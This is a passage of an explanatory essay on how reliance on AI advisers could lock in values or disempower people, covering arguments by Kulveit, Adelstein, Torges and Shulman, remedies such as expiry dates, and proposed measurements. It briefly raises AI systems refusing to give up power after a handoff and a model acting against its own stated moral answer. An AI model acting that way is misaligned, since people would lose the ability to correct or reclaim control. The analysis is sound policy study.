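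If AI did most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI companies and police the country with machines that never refuse an order. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing laws mean. This could happen without anyone planning it, because a country that keeps people in jobs that AI does better may fall behind its rivals, which gives each government a reason to let AI replace them.

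Kulveit and colleagues also argue that fixing one part of the problem can worsen another. If a government taxed AI profits to support people who had lost their jobs, those people would depend more on the government, while it would depend less on them.

This argument relies on history and incentives, without much data. The paper reports that workers' share of the American economy has stayed at around 60% for over a century, so the shift it predicts had not shown up there. Norway has a lot of oil and a healthy democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a state has other sources of income. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Recent progress has been fast enough to make that assumption reasonable for planning, but it doesn't show how institutions would respond. The best-supported part of the argument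 is the narrower claim that people can lose skills they hand over to machines, as the Polish doctors may have done.

### Whether people or AI would be more likely to lock in values

Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, thinks that leaving people in charge may be the greater risk. He points out that people have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods, and they might use advanced technology to make today's moral mistakes permanent. One of his six conditions for handing control to AI is that the system be reflective, so that it would keep revising its values. He adds that AI models, when asked, already seem to express more concern about lock-in than most people do. This is only mildly reassuring, since Claude Mythos 5 could answer a moral question correctly and then act against its answer.

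He also argues that keeping the same values for thousands of years would be as bad as the ancient Egyptians imposing theirs on every later society. But if values drift freely, the ones that spread best will prevail, whether or not they are good. Values that drift for that long will seem strange to us anyway, so he thinks people should want careful reasoning to guide the change.

His critics doubt that people could undo a handoff, even through the legal process he proposes. One reader on Forethought's website posted an AI-generated critique of the essay, according to which no legal process could force AI systems to give up power once they were far more intelligent than people and ran the infrastructure. Another reader doubted that anybody could verify alignment "robustly, forever".

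Adelstein accepts that people who keep power for now can still hand it over later, but he doesn't think keeping it is obviously less risky than giving it to AI systems that might later pass it back. People who keep power can hand it over whenever they choose, but after that they can take it back only if the AI system allows it or they still have the means to force it. This favours waiting, unless someone is likely to lock in bad values in the meantime. Shulman's loyalty score is one way that could happen with people fully in charge.

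Tests meant to make a handoff safe could themselves cause lock-in. In a podcast, Adelstein and Fin Moorhouse discussed how rejecting moral conclusions that look weird could lock in something mediocre, according to Forethought's summary. If developers discard every version of a model that reaches strange conclusions, the version they keep will share today's views, including the mistaken ones. Adelstein and Moorhouse also discussed whether a handoff should be reversible, or whether people should bind themselves to it, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast. A binding handoff would stop people from abandoning a good system in a panic, but also from leaving a bad one.

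In *How long is the long reflection?* (Forethought, November 2026), Stefan Torges gives a different reason for keeping people involved. In 2018 MacAskill imagined 10 billion people spending 10,000 years debating what to value. Some researchers now think AI could shorten this "long reflection" to months. Torges argues that reflection includes both learning facts and becoming a person with different values. AI can speed up learning enormously, but he thinks people change their values only through experience and practice, which take a human lifetime.

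The tax example shows what he means. Suppose a minister gives the poorest fifth a weight of 0.15 and therefore prefers policy A. An AI adviser predicts that after ten years of careful thought, the minister would choose 0.4 and prefer policy B. The prediction may be a good reason to think again, but it doesn't make the minister care more about the poor. It also depends on the kind of thinking the adviser simulated. Ten years of reading economics and ten years of working in a shelter might lead to different weights, and somebody would still have to choose between them.

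Torges accepts deferring to AI on facts once it has proved reliable. He objects to deferring on values because people would be handing the future to wiser versions of themselves whom they might not understand or agree with. This objection assumes that values are at least partly chosen. He grants that if there are moral truths, and understanding them would by itself make people act on them, learning alone would be enough. Adelstein could also answer that animals and digital minds would suffer while people took centuries to reflect. But slow reflection does not lock in values as long as people remain free to change their minds and act on the change.

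### Remedies

The simplest remedy is an expiry date. A parliament could let its permission to use an AI adviser lapse after two years unless it voted to renew it, and do the same for major policies based on the advice. This works against inertia because continuing would require a vote. It fails if renewal becomes routine, or if members ask the same adviser whether to renew.

Shulman suggests holding elections more often if technological change speeds up tenfold or more, though in the United States that would probably take a constitutional amendment. He also wants the rules built into the most powerful AI systems to require broad agreement, perhaps a supermajority, with rival parties able to audit them. A supermajority requirement would make it harder for one party to impose its values, but it would also make a shared mistake harder to correct. Adding an expiry date would help, since the rules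 would then need broad support to continue as well as to start.

Using several models protects against lock-in only if their advice differs. In the feedback example, suppose half the public used a model fixed at 60 and the other half used a model fixed at 20. Differences within each half would disappear, but the two halves would end up 40 points apart. Qiu and colleagues similarly warn that giving everyone a personal model would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. That could be bad for politics, but it is better than everyone sharing a single view. Governments should therefore compare models' recommendations before choosing which models to use.

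Keeping staff who can work without AI makes other remedies, such as expiry dates, credible, because a parliament that can't do without its AI adviser will renew it when its term expires. But even these staff may have absorbed a model's values if they have read its briefs for ten years. A government therefore also needs to hear from people who form their views independently of the model, such as opposition parties and citizens' assemblies.

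None of these would stop a ruler who wanted lock-in. Shulman suggests that AI companies refuse to supply propaganda systems to such rulers, but admits that powerful models anyone can download would undermine this. He also hopes that explaining the danger would deter some rulers, since few want to be deluded themselves.

### What researchers could measure now

Each year, researchers could give the same 200 policy choices to every leading model and to human advisers from many countries and parties. If the models agreed with one another much more than the advisers did, and the difference grew with each generation of models, governments would have a clear warning that they were losing independent advice.

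Testing the feedback loop requires an experiment. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies run randomised trials, or that outsiders use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. One group could spend six months with a chatbot that its developer retrained every month on that group's opinions, a second with a chatbot that stayed the same, and a third with none. The researchers would then show everyone strong new evidence against the most common view in their group. If the first group's opinions had converged but its members changed their minds as readily as the others, the feedback loop would have made their opinions more alike without locking them in. If the first group resisted the evidence more than the others, that would be the first direct sign of lock-in.

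Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. Governments could publish similar figures about their own decisions, including which models each ministry uses and how often ministers adopt a recommendation unchanged. They could also switch off an AI adviser for two weeks and see what work stops. A finance ministry that couldn't draft a budget during that time would have to rebuild its staff before an expiry date could protect it.
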